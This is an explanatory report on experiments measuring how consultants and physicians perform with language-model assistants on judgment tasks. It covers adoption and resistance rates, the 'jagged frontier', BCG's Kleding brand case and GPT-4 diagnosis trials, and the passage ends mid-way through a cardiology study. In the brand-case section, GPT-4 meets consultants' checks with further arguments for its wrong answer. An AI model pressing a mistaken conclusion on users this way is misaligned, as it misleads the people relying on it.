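# How experts perform with language-model assistants on judgment tasks, and what this means for military analysts

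## How the experiments are designed and scored

A language-model assistant is a general text-generating AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that a professional can consult during a task. A physician might describe a patient's symptoms to it and ask for a diagnosis, and an intelligence analyst might ask it to weigh conflicting reports of a troop movement. Both are judgment tasks, in which a person must reach a conclusion from incomplete or conflicting evidence. Over the past few years, researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether professionals reach better conclusions with an assistant. They usually do, but on some tasks they do worse than colleagues working without one, and those tasks may look just like the others. Armed forces that give these tools to their analysts need to know how far such results can guide them, which depends on how the researchers made their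 comparisons and what they counted as success.

### Separate groups, or the same expert twice

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants either to use the assistant or to join a control group that works without it, then compare the two groups' results. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute any difference too large to be due to chance to the assistant. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory versions of this design, which isolate causes well, from field versions, which are closer to ordinary work.

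Comparing assisted and unaided groups shows little beyond the assistant's net effect. If 76% of assisted physicians and 70% of unaided ones reach the right diagnosis, nobody can tell which assisted physicians would have been right alone, or whether the assistant led some of them to abandon a correct answer.

To measure how advice changes an expert's judgment, researchers have to record what the expert thought before seeing it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer of an assistant called CORA and the medical texts it cited, and then kept or changed their choice. This produced 736 pairs of answers. The study had no group that reconsidered without CORA's advice,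 so, as the researchers acknowledge, it cannot separate CORA's effect from the effect of reconsidering.

Most experiments on how people use AI advice have a before-and-after design. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this design. They also found that 20 of the 22 recruited novices, so trials with working professionals are a small part of this literature.

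Many studies add a third condition, in which the model works alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. Without such figures, researchers could not tell whether a good assisted score meant that person and model had each contributed something or that the person had only copied the model's answers.

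### The frontier

The frontier is the boundary between tasks a given model does well enough to help an expert, which lie inside it, and tasks the model gets wrong, which lie outside. It is uneven because a model may manage something experts find hard and fail at something they find routine. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users often get a correct answer to one question and a confident, plausible, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A high average score is therefore little help to someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

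Writers use "frontier" for two things that are easy to confuse: the line beyond which the model, working alone, gets tasks wrong, and the line beyond which people do worse with the model than without it. Researchers can find the model's own errors without experts, by running it on tasks with known answers, but they have to run the experiment to find out whether people do worse with the model. They can therefore use the model's errors to predict where assisted experts will do worse. Under the second meaning, it is circular to say that experts did worse because a task lay outside the frontier, since "outside" is defined by their doing worse.

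Riedl and Weidmann's evidence for the prediction is mixed. They reanalysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people classified the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. Assisted participants saw an AI recommendation with an explanation but could not reply to it. On every item the AI got wrong, they scored below unaided people. In the main dataset, where people could converse with a language model, they did better than they had unaided, even on questions the model could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann credit the conversation, in which people draw out useful material and check it for errors. That may be right, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, and neither tested professionals on their own work. A model's failure on a task is therefore a strong reason for caution when an expert receives a finished answer, and a weaker one when the expert can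 question it.

### Counting corrected errors and new ones

Suppose an expert judges 100 cases, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert first right** | 60 cases: all 60 stay right | 10 cases: the expert keeps the right answer in 6 and abandons it in 4 |
| **Expert first wrong** | 20 cases: the expert switches to the right answer in 10 and stays wrong in 10 | 10 cases: all 10 stay wrong |

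Unaided, the expert was right in 70 cases. The model alone was right in 80. With advice the expert ends up right in 76.

Two rates describe the cells where the expert and the model disagree. The adoption rate is how often the expert switched to the right answer when the expert was first wrong and the model was right (10 of 20 cases, or 50%). The resistance rate is how often the expert kept the right answer when the expert was first right and the model was wrong (6 of 10 cases, or 60%). Ideally both would be 100%. Raees and Papangelis trace both rates to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, who called them "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Both require a recorded first answer, so trials that only compare groups cannot report them.

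As long as experts change their answers only in those two cells, the effect of the advice is simple arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (share of cases with expert wrong and model right × adoption rate) − (share with expert right and model wrong × (1 − resistance rate))

In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.10 × 0.40, or 6 percentage points. Very different habits can produce the same 6 points. The next table shows three experts judging the same 100 cases. Its last column shows how many answers each would get right if the model were always wrong and their habits did not change.

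| Expert | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Right after advice | Right if the model always errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 76 | 42 |
| Deferential | 80% | 0% | 16 | 10 | 76 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 30% | 100% | 6 | 0 | 76 | 70 |

These three people perform very differently outside the frontier, but an experimenter who reported only their average accuracy would rate them as equally good users of the assistant. Researchers most often report this average. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured plain accuracy, 10 measured the adoption rate and 9 measured the resistance rate.

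The dermatology trial shows the pattern with real physicians. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 errors and made 23 new ones. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate 64.6%. CORA was wrong in 17 of the 23 cases with new errors. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's correct initial answer, but the physician changed it to a wrong one. The arithmetic above omits such cases.

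Researchers often use two terms for misplaced reliance. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with less checking than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given better results. The deferential expert's figures suggest automation bias and the stubborn expert's suggest algorithm aversion, but they do not prove it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, also bases its definitions on how reliable the machine is. If a model is right 99 times in 100 and someone has no way to check a case, following the model is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

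A person can show less of one bias without showing more of the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that someone free of automation bias may be using the advice well. They also repeat an older distinction between errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Adoption and resistance rates measure only errors of commission. If an assistant's summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, and the analyst never looks for it, these rates will not show why the judgment went wrong.

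### Right answers, good marks and planted errors

These calculations need a known right answer. Exam questions and past cases with recorded outcomes have one. A strategy memo or legal brief often doesn't, so researchers ask graders to mark its quality, usually without telling them who had the assistant. Clear, well-organised work is useful and earns higher marks, but it can still be wrong. In the consulting experiment, graders who did not know the right answer gave assisted recommendations higher marks for coherence and persuasiveness even when the recommendations were wrong. A persuasive but wrong intelligence assessment would be especially dangerous, because the commander reading it would not know the right answer either.

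Researchers also have to decide where the model's mistakes will come from. They can use the errors a model makes naturally, as Chanda and colleagues did. Those errors are realistic but scarce when the model is good. CORA was wrong in about one case in eight, and there were only 48 cases out of 736 where it was wrong and the physician had been right. The resistance rate is calculated from only those 48 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 51% to 78%.

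Researchers can instead write wrong answers and present them as the model's. They can then create as many test cases as they want and show every participant the same error. But a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model would produce. The frequency of errors also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore make participants more careful than they would be with a tool that rarely fails.

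### What practitioners say about the limits of these trials

Some problems arise even when researchers design the comparison carefully. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials. ("Uplift" is the field's term for the improvement an AI system brings, although some trials find none.) The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. The most common subject was biology and biological risk, and the median study had 110 participants.

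The complaint most specific to AI was that companies update their models, often without notice, so the model being tested can change during a study. One interviewee, preparing a cybersecurity study, saw a model begin to refuse more requests under the same name and could no longer get the earlier version back. In a three-month trial of such a model, this person said, "you're comparing apples and oranges". If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, they are not all receiving the same treatment. If the update reaches everyone alike, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system over those months rather than the effect of any particular model.

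It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. A participant told to work without it can open a chatbot in another window, whereas a drug-trial patient given the placebo probably cannot obtain the drug. Researchers respond by monitoring use, blocking websites, handing out restricted laptops or offering an amnesty at the end for people who admit they cheated. They also have to decide what "without AI" should mean now that ordinary software contains so much of it. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so any measured gain is a gain over a particular earlier tool.

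Participants differ in how well they use a model, and a beginner might do much better after six months of practice. Participants also know whether they have the assistant, so their expectations affect the result. Experts are also expensive, and one interviewee studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Paskov and colleagues collected interviewees' experiences but did not measure how much each problem distorts results, so readers can use their list to decide what to check in a trial but not how much to discount its results.

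Trial results can become outdated as newer models replace the ones tested. Researchers can rerun an automated test on a new model at once, but to repeat a trial with people they must recruit again. Riedl and Weidmann's paper is from November 2026, but its participants used two models from 2024. Fixing the version helps while a study is running. Chanda and colleagues used a model that allows this, but for a different reason. They wanted to test a system that a clinic could really deploy, and held that a clinic handling patients' data must be able to run the model on its own computers and freeze the version. Even if the version is frozen, a finding that a task lay outside the frontier holds only for the model tested and may be false of its successor. Findings about how people treat wrong answers should last longer, since people change more slowly than models, but they aren't permanent either.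 If Lyell and Coiera are right, experts will check less as the models they use fail less often.

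## The consulting experiment: gains on most tasks, losses on one

The experiment that introduced the idea of a frontier took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in May and June 2023. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and eight colleagues, three of them BCG staff, described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They released a working paper that September, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. Some consultants could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and others could not. Those with GPT-4 wrote clearly better plans for launching a product, but they were more likely than those without it to give the wrong answer on a business case that most unaided consultants solved.

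### The consultants and the three conditions

The 758 consultants who completed the experiment were highly selected but junior. BCG accepts about 1% of applicants, and it says the participants had up to four years of work experience on average. All of them had volunteered, and they made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. The researchers caution that more senior managers might respond differently.

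The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two tasks. One group of 385 planned the launch of a new shoe, and the other group of 373 advised a clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. Everyone first did a similar task without AI so the researchers could measure each person's skill. Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a 30-minute overview of how to write good prompts (the instructions a user types to the model).

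GPT-4 ran on a company platform that recorded every prompt and reply. Consultants could ignore it, but 97.6% of those with access used it at least once. The researchers say the setting strongly encouraged AI use, so the results may not apply to workplaces where people decide for themselves whether to try it.

The consultants had good reason to take the work seriously. Those who made an honest effort earned a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, though the bottom 5% of performers lost it. BCG also told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top 20%. Consultants gained nothing by working faster, because the firm's appraisals do not reward finishing before a deadline.

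BCG collected the data and gave them to the academics to analyze. One author, Karim Lakhani, was advising the firm on AI strategy at the time. These ties might make a reader suspicious of the gains, but a firm eager for good results probably wouldn't have designed the brand case, on which consultants did worse with AI.

### Eighteen questions about a shoe

The product-launch group had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about developing a shoe for an underserved market or sport, from first idea to launch. Consultants proposed at least ten ideas, picked the best, described a prototype, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and a memo to the boss, planned a focus group and drafted a press release. For the last question, they outlined a 2,500-word article about the whole process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions covered almost every step of product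 development there.

Before any consultant began, the researchers tried the questions on GPT-4 and found that simple prompts produced useful answers, so they already had reason to place the work inside the frontier.

Such questions have no single right answer, so ten business students marked the responses from 1 to 10 for creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. Each response got marks from three of the students, who did not know which consultants had used GPT-4.

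| Product launch | Unaided | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes taken to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |

The paper's headline figure of 12.2% more tasks completed is a relative increase. The share of questions completed rose by about 10 percentage points. Participants had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by how soon people reached the last question. On average, consultants with GPT-4 reached it 25% sooner.

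The difference in marks is very large. The paper's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would have a higher average mark than a randomly chosen unaided consultant about 93% of the time, or 98% of the time if the consultant with GPT-4 had also received the overview.

The researchers checked in several ways whether fluent text had swayed the graders. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes left the gains almost unchanged. Three graders with training in design and experience of footwear then marked the answers to all 18 questions again, and their marks showed somewhat larger gains, of 36% and 39%. In a separate exercise, design-trained graders judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, one at a time, and the gains were smaller, at 12% and 14%. GPT-4 helped by every measure, but it seems to have improved finished business documents more than it improved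 the raw ideas.

Using the model also made the ideas more alike, with BCG putting the fall in diversity at 41%. A firm that asks twenty people for ideas, hoping one will think of something the others missed, benefits less if all twenty consult the same model, even when each person's list is better than the one they would have written alone.

Many consultants handed in GPT-4's text with few changes. The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* compared each submitted answer with the most similar GPT-4 reply, character by character, on a scale from 0 (everything changed) to 1 (an exact copy). Consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, which a person can reach by changing a few words. Those who copied more received higher marks. BCG calculated that each 10% departure from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking.

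The researchers warn against concluding that the consultants' own contribution was worthless or harmful. They point out that the measure would not distinguish someone who pasted in the model's first reply from someone who spent half an hour getting a good answer out of it and then copied that whole. The main results also don't include marks for GPT-4 working alone.

Weaker consultants gained the most. Those who had scored in the lower half on the first assignment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's summary of the published paper. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they compare people's marks with their own earlier marks, and people who do unusually badly on one assignment tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

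### Why the published gain is below 40%

In the published results, GPT-4 raised quality by about 32%. People who cite this experiment often give the figure as 40%, which comes from the 2023 working paper and is repeated in BCG's account.

In the working paper, two graders marked each answer. Unaided consultants averaged 4.10, and scores were 38% higher with GPT-4 and 43% higher with GPT-4 plus the overview. In the published version, which has three graders per answer, the unaided average rises to 4.38, while the averages of the two assisted groups change by less than 0.03 of a mark. The percentage gains are therefore smaller almost entirely because unaided work received higher marks, which reduced the average gain from about 1.65 marks to 1.39 and raised the baseline it is divided by.

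Percentages are a poor way to express gains on a scale like this one, because they depend on the average mark for unaided work. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark the answers, and the gains were 1.2 and 1.35 marks, only a little smaller than under the human graders. But GPT-4 gave higher marks overall, with an average of 7.1 for unaided work, so these gains came out as 17% and 19%. The gain in marks, or how often an assisted consultant outscored an unaided one, is a better measure of how much the assistant helped.

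### The brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, an invented clothing company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. He wanted to know which single brand to invest in to increase revenue, and unlike in the earlier task, the choice had a right answer. The consultants had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice with data or quotations, and suggested ways to improve the brand.

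The consultants worked from a spreadsheet of financial results for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. Although the spreadsheet looked sufficient for the decision, the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant, and a consultant who read both carefully would choose a different brand from the one the figures seemed to favour. To take an invented example, one brand's sales might have grown fastest, but a manager mentioned in passing that the growth came from a single large order that would not recur. The sales figures would still be correct, but the growth would no longer be a reason to invest.

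GPT-4 picked the wrong brand when the researchers gave it the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, it handled the surface figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. It gave the decisive evidence too little weight rather than inventing facts, and that kind of error is harder for a user to catch than a false number.

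The researchers designed the case to have this effect. They started with a case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews and revised it several times, until people could solve it but GPT-4's first attempt failed. The case was outside the frontier in that sense, but BCG points out that a consultant could still reach the right answer with GPT-4's help by prompting it to work through the problem.

| Brand case | Unaided | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
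|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% (109 of 129) | 71% (84 of 119) | 60% (75 of 125) |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Overall, 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand, compared with 84% of those without it. The paper's abstract describes this 19-point gap as "19% less likely", while BCG writes that performance was 23% worse, because it divides the 19 points by the unaided score of 84%. The loss looks larger still when measured by errors, since the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 16% to 35%.

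The loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The paper's standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 points for consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, and 14 to 35 points for those who had both.

Because access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, about 84% of the consultants who had it would presumably have solved the case without it. Among those who would have solved it, access to the model therefore led at least 16% to a wrong answer, and at least 29% in the group that also had the overview. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 helped anyone who would otherwise have failed.

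How the consultants went wrong is less clear. The Harvard institute's summary attributes their errors to over-reliance on the model, which is probably right in a broad sense but covers two different failures. Some consultants may have read the interviews, begun to favour the right brand and then deferred to GPT-4. Others may have pasted everything into the model without reading the interviews closely enough to form their own view. The experiment only compared groups, so it provides no adoption and resistance rates to help separate the two.

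The time figures are consistent with the second possibility but don't prove it. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner, perhaps partly because they spent less time reading. They had little need to hurry, since even consultants without GPT-4 finished with an average of 22 minutes left. But GPT-4 also speeds up writing, and the task ended with a written note, so a consultant could have read just as carefully and still finished sooner.

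Many participants told BCG in informal conversations that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. Some consultants did try to check it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 who worked on the case did so, and that GPT-4 answered with further arguments for its original choice.

Consultants also differed in how they shared the work with the model. In the working paper, "centaurs" kept some parts of the job for themselves and gave others to GPT-4, while "cyborgs" worked with it on every part. One centaur analysed the data, settled on a brand and only then asked GPT-4 to draft the memo. Centaurs were the most accurate of the assisted consultants, according to Fortune (2026). Since people chose their own way of working, this may only mean that better analysts prefer to do their own analysis.

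### The overview that did not help

On the brand case, the consultants who had received some training did worst, and only 60% of them chose the right brand. The training began with advice on using GPT-4, followed by a worked example and practice on the assignment they had just completed unaided. The trainers also showed the brand-case group an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem.

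The people who heard this warning did far worse than people without GPT-4, which is strong evidence that the warning was not enough. The evidence that the overview did harm is much weaker. The gap between the two assisted groups, 60% with the overview against 71% without it, is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one in twelve such experiments. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 22 percentage points to a gain of about one.

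BCG wonders whether training made people overconfident about their skill with GPT-4. A simpler possibility is that it taught them to use the model more. In the product launch, trained consultants copied more of GPT-4's text than untrained ones and got slightly higher marks. In the brand case, they finished about five minutes sooner than other consultants with GPT-4. The differences in marks and time are statistically firmer than the gap in correctness. If training mainly made people rely on the model, it would help them where the model was good and hurt them where it was wrong. But the researchers measured copying only in the product launch, so this explanation remains a guess for the brand case.

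The half-hour overview also mixed a warning with encouragement and advice on getting good results from the tool, so it is a poor test of what the warning would do by itself.

### Wrong answers that read well

The researchers also had the notes to the chief executive graded for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The graders were BCG consultants who had taken no part in the experiment and business students with grading experience, and neither group knew which brand was right. The working paper called the result "recommendation quality". The published paper renamed it "subjective coherence quality", which is more accurate because a note could score well while recommending the wrong brand.

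Notes by consultants with GPT-4 scored 18% higher than unaided notes, or 25% higher if the consultants also had the overview. They scored higher whether the answer was right or wrong. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, unaided notes averaged 5.3 for coherence, and notes written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 marks more after adjustment for the consultants' skill and background. That puts the wrong answers written with GPT-4 at around 7, above the 6.0 average for unaided consultants who chose the right brand. An executive who trusted the better-argued note would often have chosen a GPT-4 user's wrong answer over a correct unaided one.

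That comparison is imprecise because only about 20 unaided consultants got the case wrong, and the margins of error on the 1.4 and 1.8 are nearly as large as the figures themselves. The consultants who erred with GPT-4 also included capable people who would have solved the case alone and who may have been better writers to begin with. Part of the advantage among wrong answers could therefore come from the consultants rather than the model. The overall rise in coherence does not have this problem, because it compares everyone in one randomly chosen group with everyone in another.

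Coherence was a poor guide to correctness even without AI. Among unaided consultants, right answers scored only about 0.6 marks higher than wrong ones.

### What one case can establish

The experiment shows that access to a capable model can make skilled, motivated professionals worse at a realistic task in their own field. The researchers tested only one such task and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens. They acknowledge that this limitation is inherent in the design.

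The researchers wrote in the working paper that it was hard to find a task that GPT-4 would fail and consultants would reliably solve, and Ethan Mollick, one of the authors, made the same point in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. This difficulty is weak evidence that such tasks were not widespread in consulting in 2023. But the researchers also needed a task with a clear right answer that fitted into an hour, and much of what consultants do would not meet those requirements, whether or not GPT-4 could handle it.

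The ratio of 18 tasks inside the frontier to one outside it also doesn't show how common each kind of task is. All 18 came from a single project, which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 was good at such work. A different choice could have produced one task inside the frontier and 18 outside.

The two assignments also differ in much more than GPT-4's ability to do them. The product launch was creative and open-ended, while the brand case was analytical and had one right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites earlier research in which people with AI gained more when creating content than when making decisions. Perhaps consultants did worse on the brand case partly because it called for a decision. That cannot fully explain the result, since the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' trial also had to decide between answers, and they became more accurate with a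 model that was usually right. Still, only the brand case asked consultants to reach one conclusion from conflicting evidence, so we should not expect the gains from the product launch to carry over to judgment tasks.

The idea of the frontier also has weaker support than the results that inspired it. Before the experiment, the researchers registered their design, conditions, outcome measures and main analyses with an online research archive, a practice meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. The registration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The experiment was therefore not a preregistered test of the frontier as a general theory, though the fall in correct answers is still real.

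A newer model might well solve the Kleding case, but that would not change how the consultants responded to the model's wrong answer. It misled many of them, even though they knew this type of problem and had time to spare, and some had been explicitly warned.

Whether an assistant is worth having depends on how common tasks outside its frontier are. In the experiment, GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers by 19 percentage points on one such task. Suppose an assistant did the same on all outside tasks and raised the share by 10 points on tasks inside the frontier. It would then do more harm than good once outside tasks made up more than about a third of the work (10 ÷ 29). The 19 comes from one case and one model, and the 10 is invented, because the researchers scored the product launch in marks rather than right answers. Nobody knows what share of a consultant's work lay outside GPT-4's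 frontier. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, so where a single wrong answer can do great damage, a much smaller share of outside tasks would outweigh the gains.

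## Why experts gain less than the model's own accuracy allows

In the brand case, consultants did worse because they used a wrong answer. Experts can also fail to use a right answer, and this can reduce their accuracy more. Both errors occurred in the dermatology trial described earlier. CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, but physicians who had seen its answers were right in only 82.6%. The trial's figures imply that in 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. In 61 of these, the physician kept the wrong answer. In another 48 cases only the physician was right at first, and in 31 of these the physician kept the right answer. Physicians therefore did better than CORA in 31 cases and worse in 67, including six in which they abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared.

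The earlier formula started from the expert's unaided accuracy. Starting from the model's accuracy instead shows what an expert must do to beat it:

accuracy with advice = model's accuracy + (share with expert right and model wrong × resistance rate) − (share with expert wrong and model right × (1 − adoption rate))

In the earlier example of 100 cases, that is 80 + 6 − 10 = 76. With the same 60% resistance rate, the expert would have needed an adoption rate above 70% to beat the model.

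The better the model, the higher the adoption rate an expert needs to beat it. Suppose the expert still gets 70 cases right alone but the model gets 95, and in only 2 cases is the expert right and the model wrong. The model alone is then right in 27 cases. An expert with a 60% resistance rate now needs an adoption rate of about 96% to beat the model. One who adopts 90% of the model's corrections gets 93.5 cases right, far more than 70 but still fewer than 95. An expert can therefore use a very good model well and still score below it. The gap becomes worrying when experts gain only a small part of the improvement the model makes possible.

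### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

That happened in an early trial of GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. About half were fully qualified and the rest were residents, who are still in specialist training. Everyone could use ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

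The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and from an unpublished collection, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders did not know which physicians had access to GPT-4. They marked the whole form, so the score reflects the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

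Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 working without a physician had a median score of 92% on the same cases. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4.

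Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, had been confident that the chatbot would help and said he was shocked by the results, according to The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report.

The 16-point figure is uncertain because it rests on three runs of six cases, and its confidence interval stretches from 2 to 30 points. The marking scheme may also have favoured GPT-4, because it rewarded complete forms and fatigue does not stop a model from completing them.

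The model's result when working alone also depended on human preparation. Clinicians had already summarized each patient's history, examination findings and test results on a page, and the researchers had refined the prompt through several versions. A physician on a ward has to collect that information and decide what matters. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue that a model should diagnose patients without a physician.

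GPT-4 is long out of date, so its 92% is only of historical interest. The way physicians handled a tool that was better than they were at the task will stay relevant for longer.

### Three ways to miss a right answer

To benefit from a model, an expert has to consult it, give it enough information to answer well, and accept the answer when it is right.

Experiments tend to hide failures at the first step, consulting the model, because participants know that the researchers are interested in it. All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4 at least once. In ordinary work people consult a model less. In February 2024 Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced an assistant that clinicians had to click a button to use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in about 60% of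 visits.

The second step went badly in the GPT-4 trial. Jonathan Chen, another of the researchers, read the chat logs and told the New York Times that physicians "were treating it like a search engine for directed questions", such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full assessment. A physician who asks about cirrhosis has already decided that it matters, so the model can answer the question perfectly and still have no chance to suggest a disease the physician hasn't considered.

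Research with laypeople suggests that a model can be much less accurate when users describe the problem themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes an experiment in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions when researchers typed in complete scenarios. When members of the public described the same scenarios in conversation, the figure fell to 34%, no better than people managed with a search engine. Participants often left out information that the diagnosis depended on. Physicians know better what to mention, so the drop is probably smaller for them, but they too leave out whatever they think is irrelevant.

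Experts may also discount an answer that contradicts their first impression. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial often weren't persuaded when the chatbot pointed out something at odds with their diagnosis, according to a New York Times report quoted in Goforth (2024). The trial only compared groups, so it cannot show how often this happened. The dermatology trial is better evidence because every physician saw CORA's answer to the full question. Physicians still rejected 36% of the corrections on offer, which cannot be explained by a failure to ask or by asking too narrowly.

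An expert can't see that the model is right, so failing to follow it isn't necessarily stubbornness. In late 2023, 29 of the 50 physicians used language models less than once a month or had never used them more than once, so they had little basis for trusting GPT-4 over their own training. A physician's reluctance to defer is also useful protection when the model's advice is wrong, as it was in trials that planted errors in it.

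### A second trial with a better result

Physicians gained more in Goh and colleagues' *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which tested 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. The cases concerned management, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. For example, a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung might need an immediate biopsy, a later one or only repeat scans, depending on the patient's life expectancy, wishes and likelihood of coming back. The physicians had an hour for five cases, which unfolded in stages, and answered in free text.

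| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from access (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted lead of GPT-4 alone over physicians without it | 16 points | 7.3 points |
| Adjusted change in time per case with GPT-4 | 82 seconds less (could be chance) | 119 seconds more |

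Scores are medians in the diagnosis trial and means in the management trial. By the adjusted figures, access to GPT-4 closed about an eighth of the gap between physicians and the model in diagnosis and nearly nine-tenths of it in management.

The two results may differ less than they appear to. The intervals for the gain from access overlap, and a 4.5-point gap between the two estimates could easily arise by chance. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than those without it on questions that asked for diagnostic decisions, and 6 points higher on questions about management. So even if the gap between the trials is real, these data don't support the explanation that GPT-4 is more useful for management than for diagnosis.

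The form of the answers probably mattered more. In the diagnosis trial, physicians could enter only three diagnoses and three next steps, and had to settle on one diagnosis. In the management trial, they wrote freely, and graders gave credit for correct points without deducting any for wrong ones, so a physician could add GPT-4's suggestions to a plan without giving up any part of it. Longer answers scored higher, but adjusting for length only reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7, so length explains at most part of it.

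Physicians with GPT-4 also spent longer on each management case, and the researchers suggest that consulting it may have helped by making them pause to think. After adjusting for time, the gain was 5.4 points. The researchers recommend a trial with a third group that is told to stop and reconsider without a model, which would separate the effect of pausing from that of the advice.

A scoring scheme that ignores wrong answers could hide harmful ones, so the researchers also rated how dangerous each response would be if someone acted on it. About 13% of responses written with GPT-4 carried a medium or high likelihood of harm, compared with 14% of those written without it.

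### Advice that arrives without a question

If experts benefit less because they don't ask the software for help or ask it only narrow questions, designers can have it assess the whole case and show the result without being asked. Two later studies did this.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, whom general cardiologists would normally refer to a subspecialist. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and the researchers randomly chose which one had AMIE. That cardiologist saw AMIE's completed assessment and could ask AMIE questions in a chat window.

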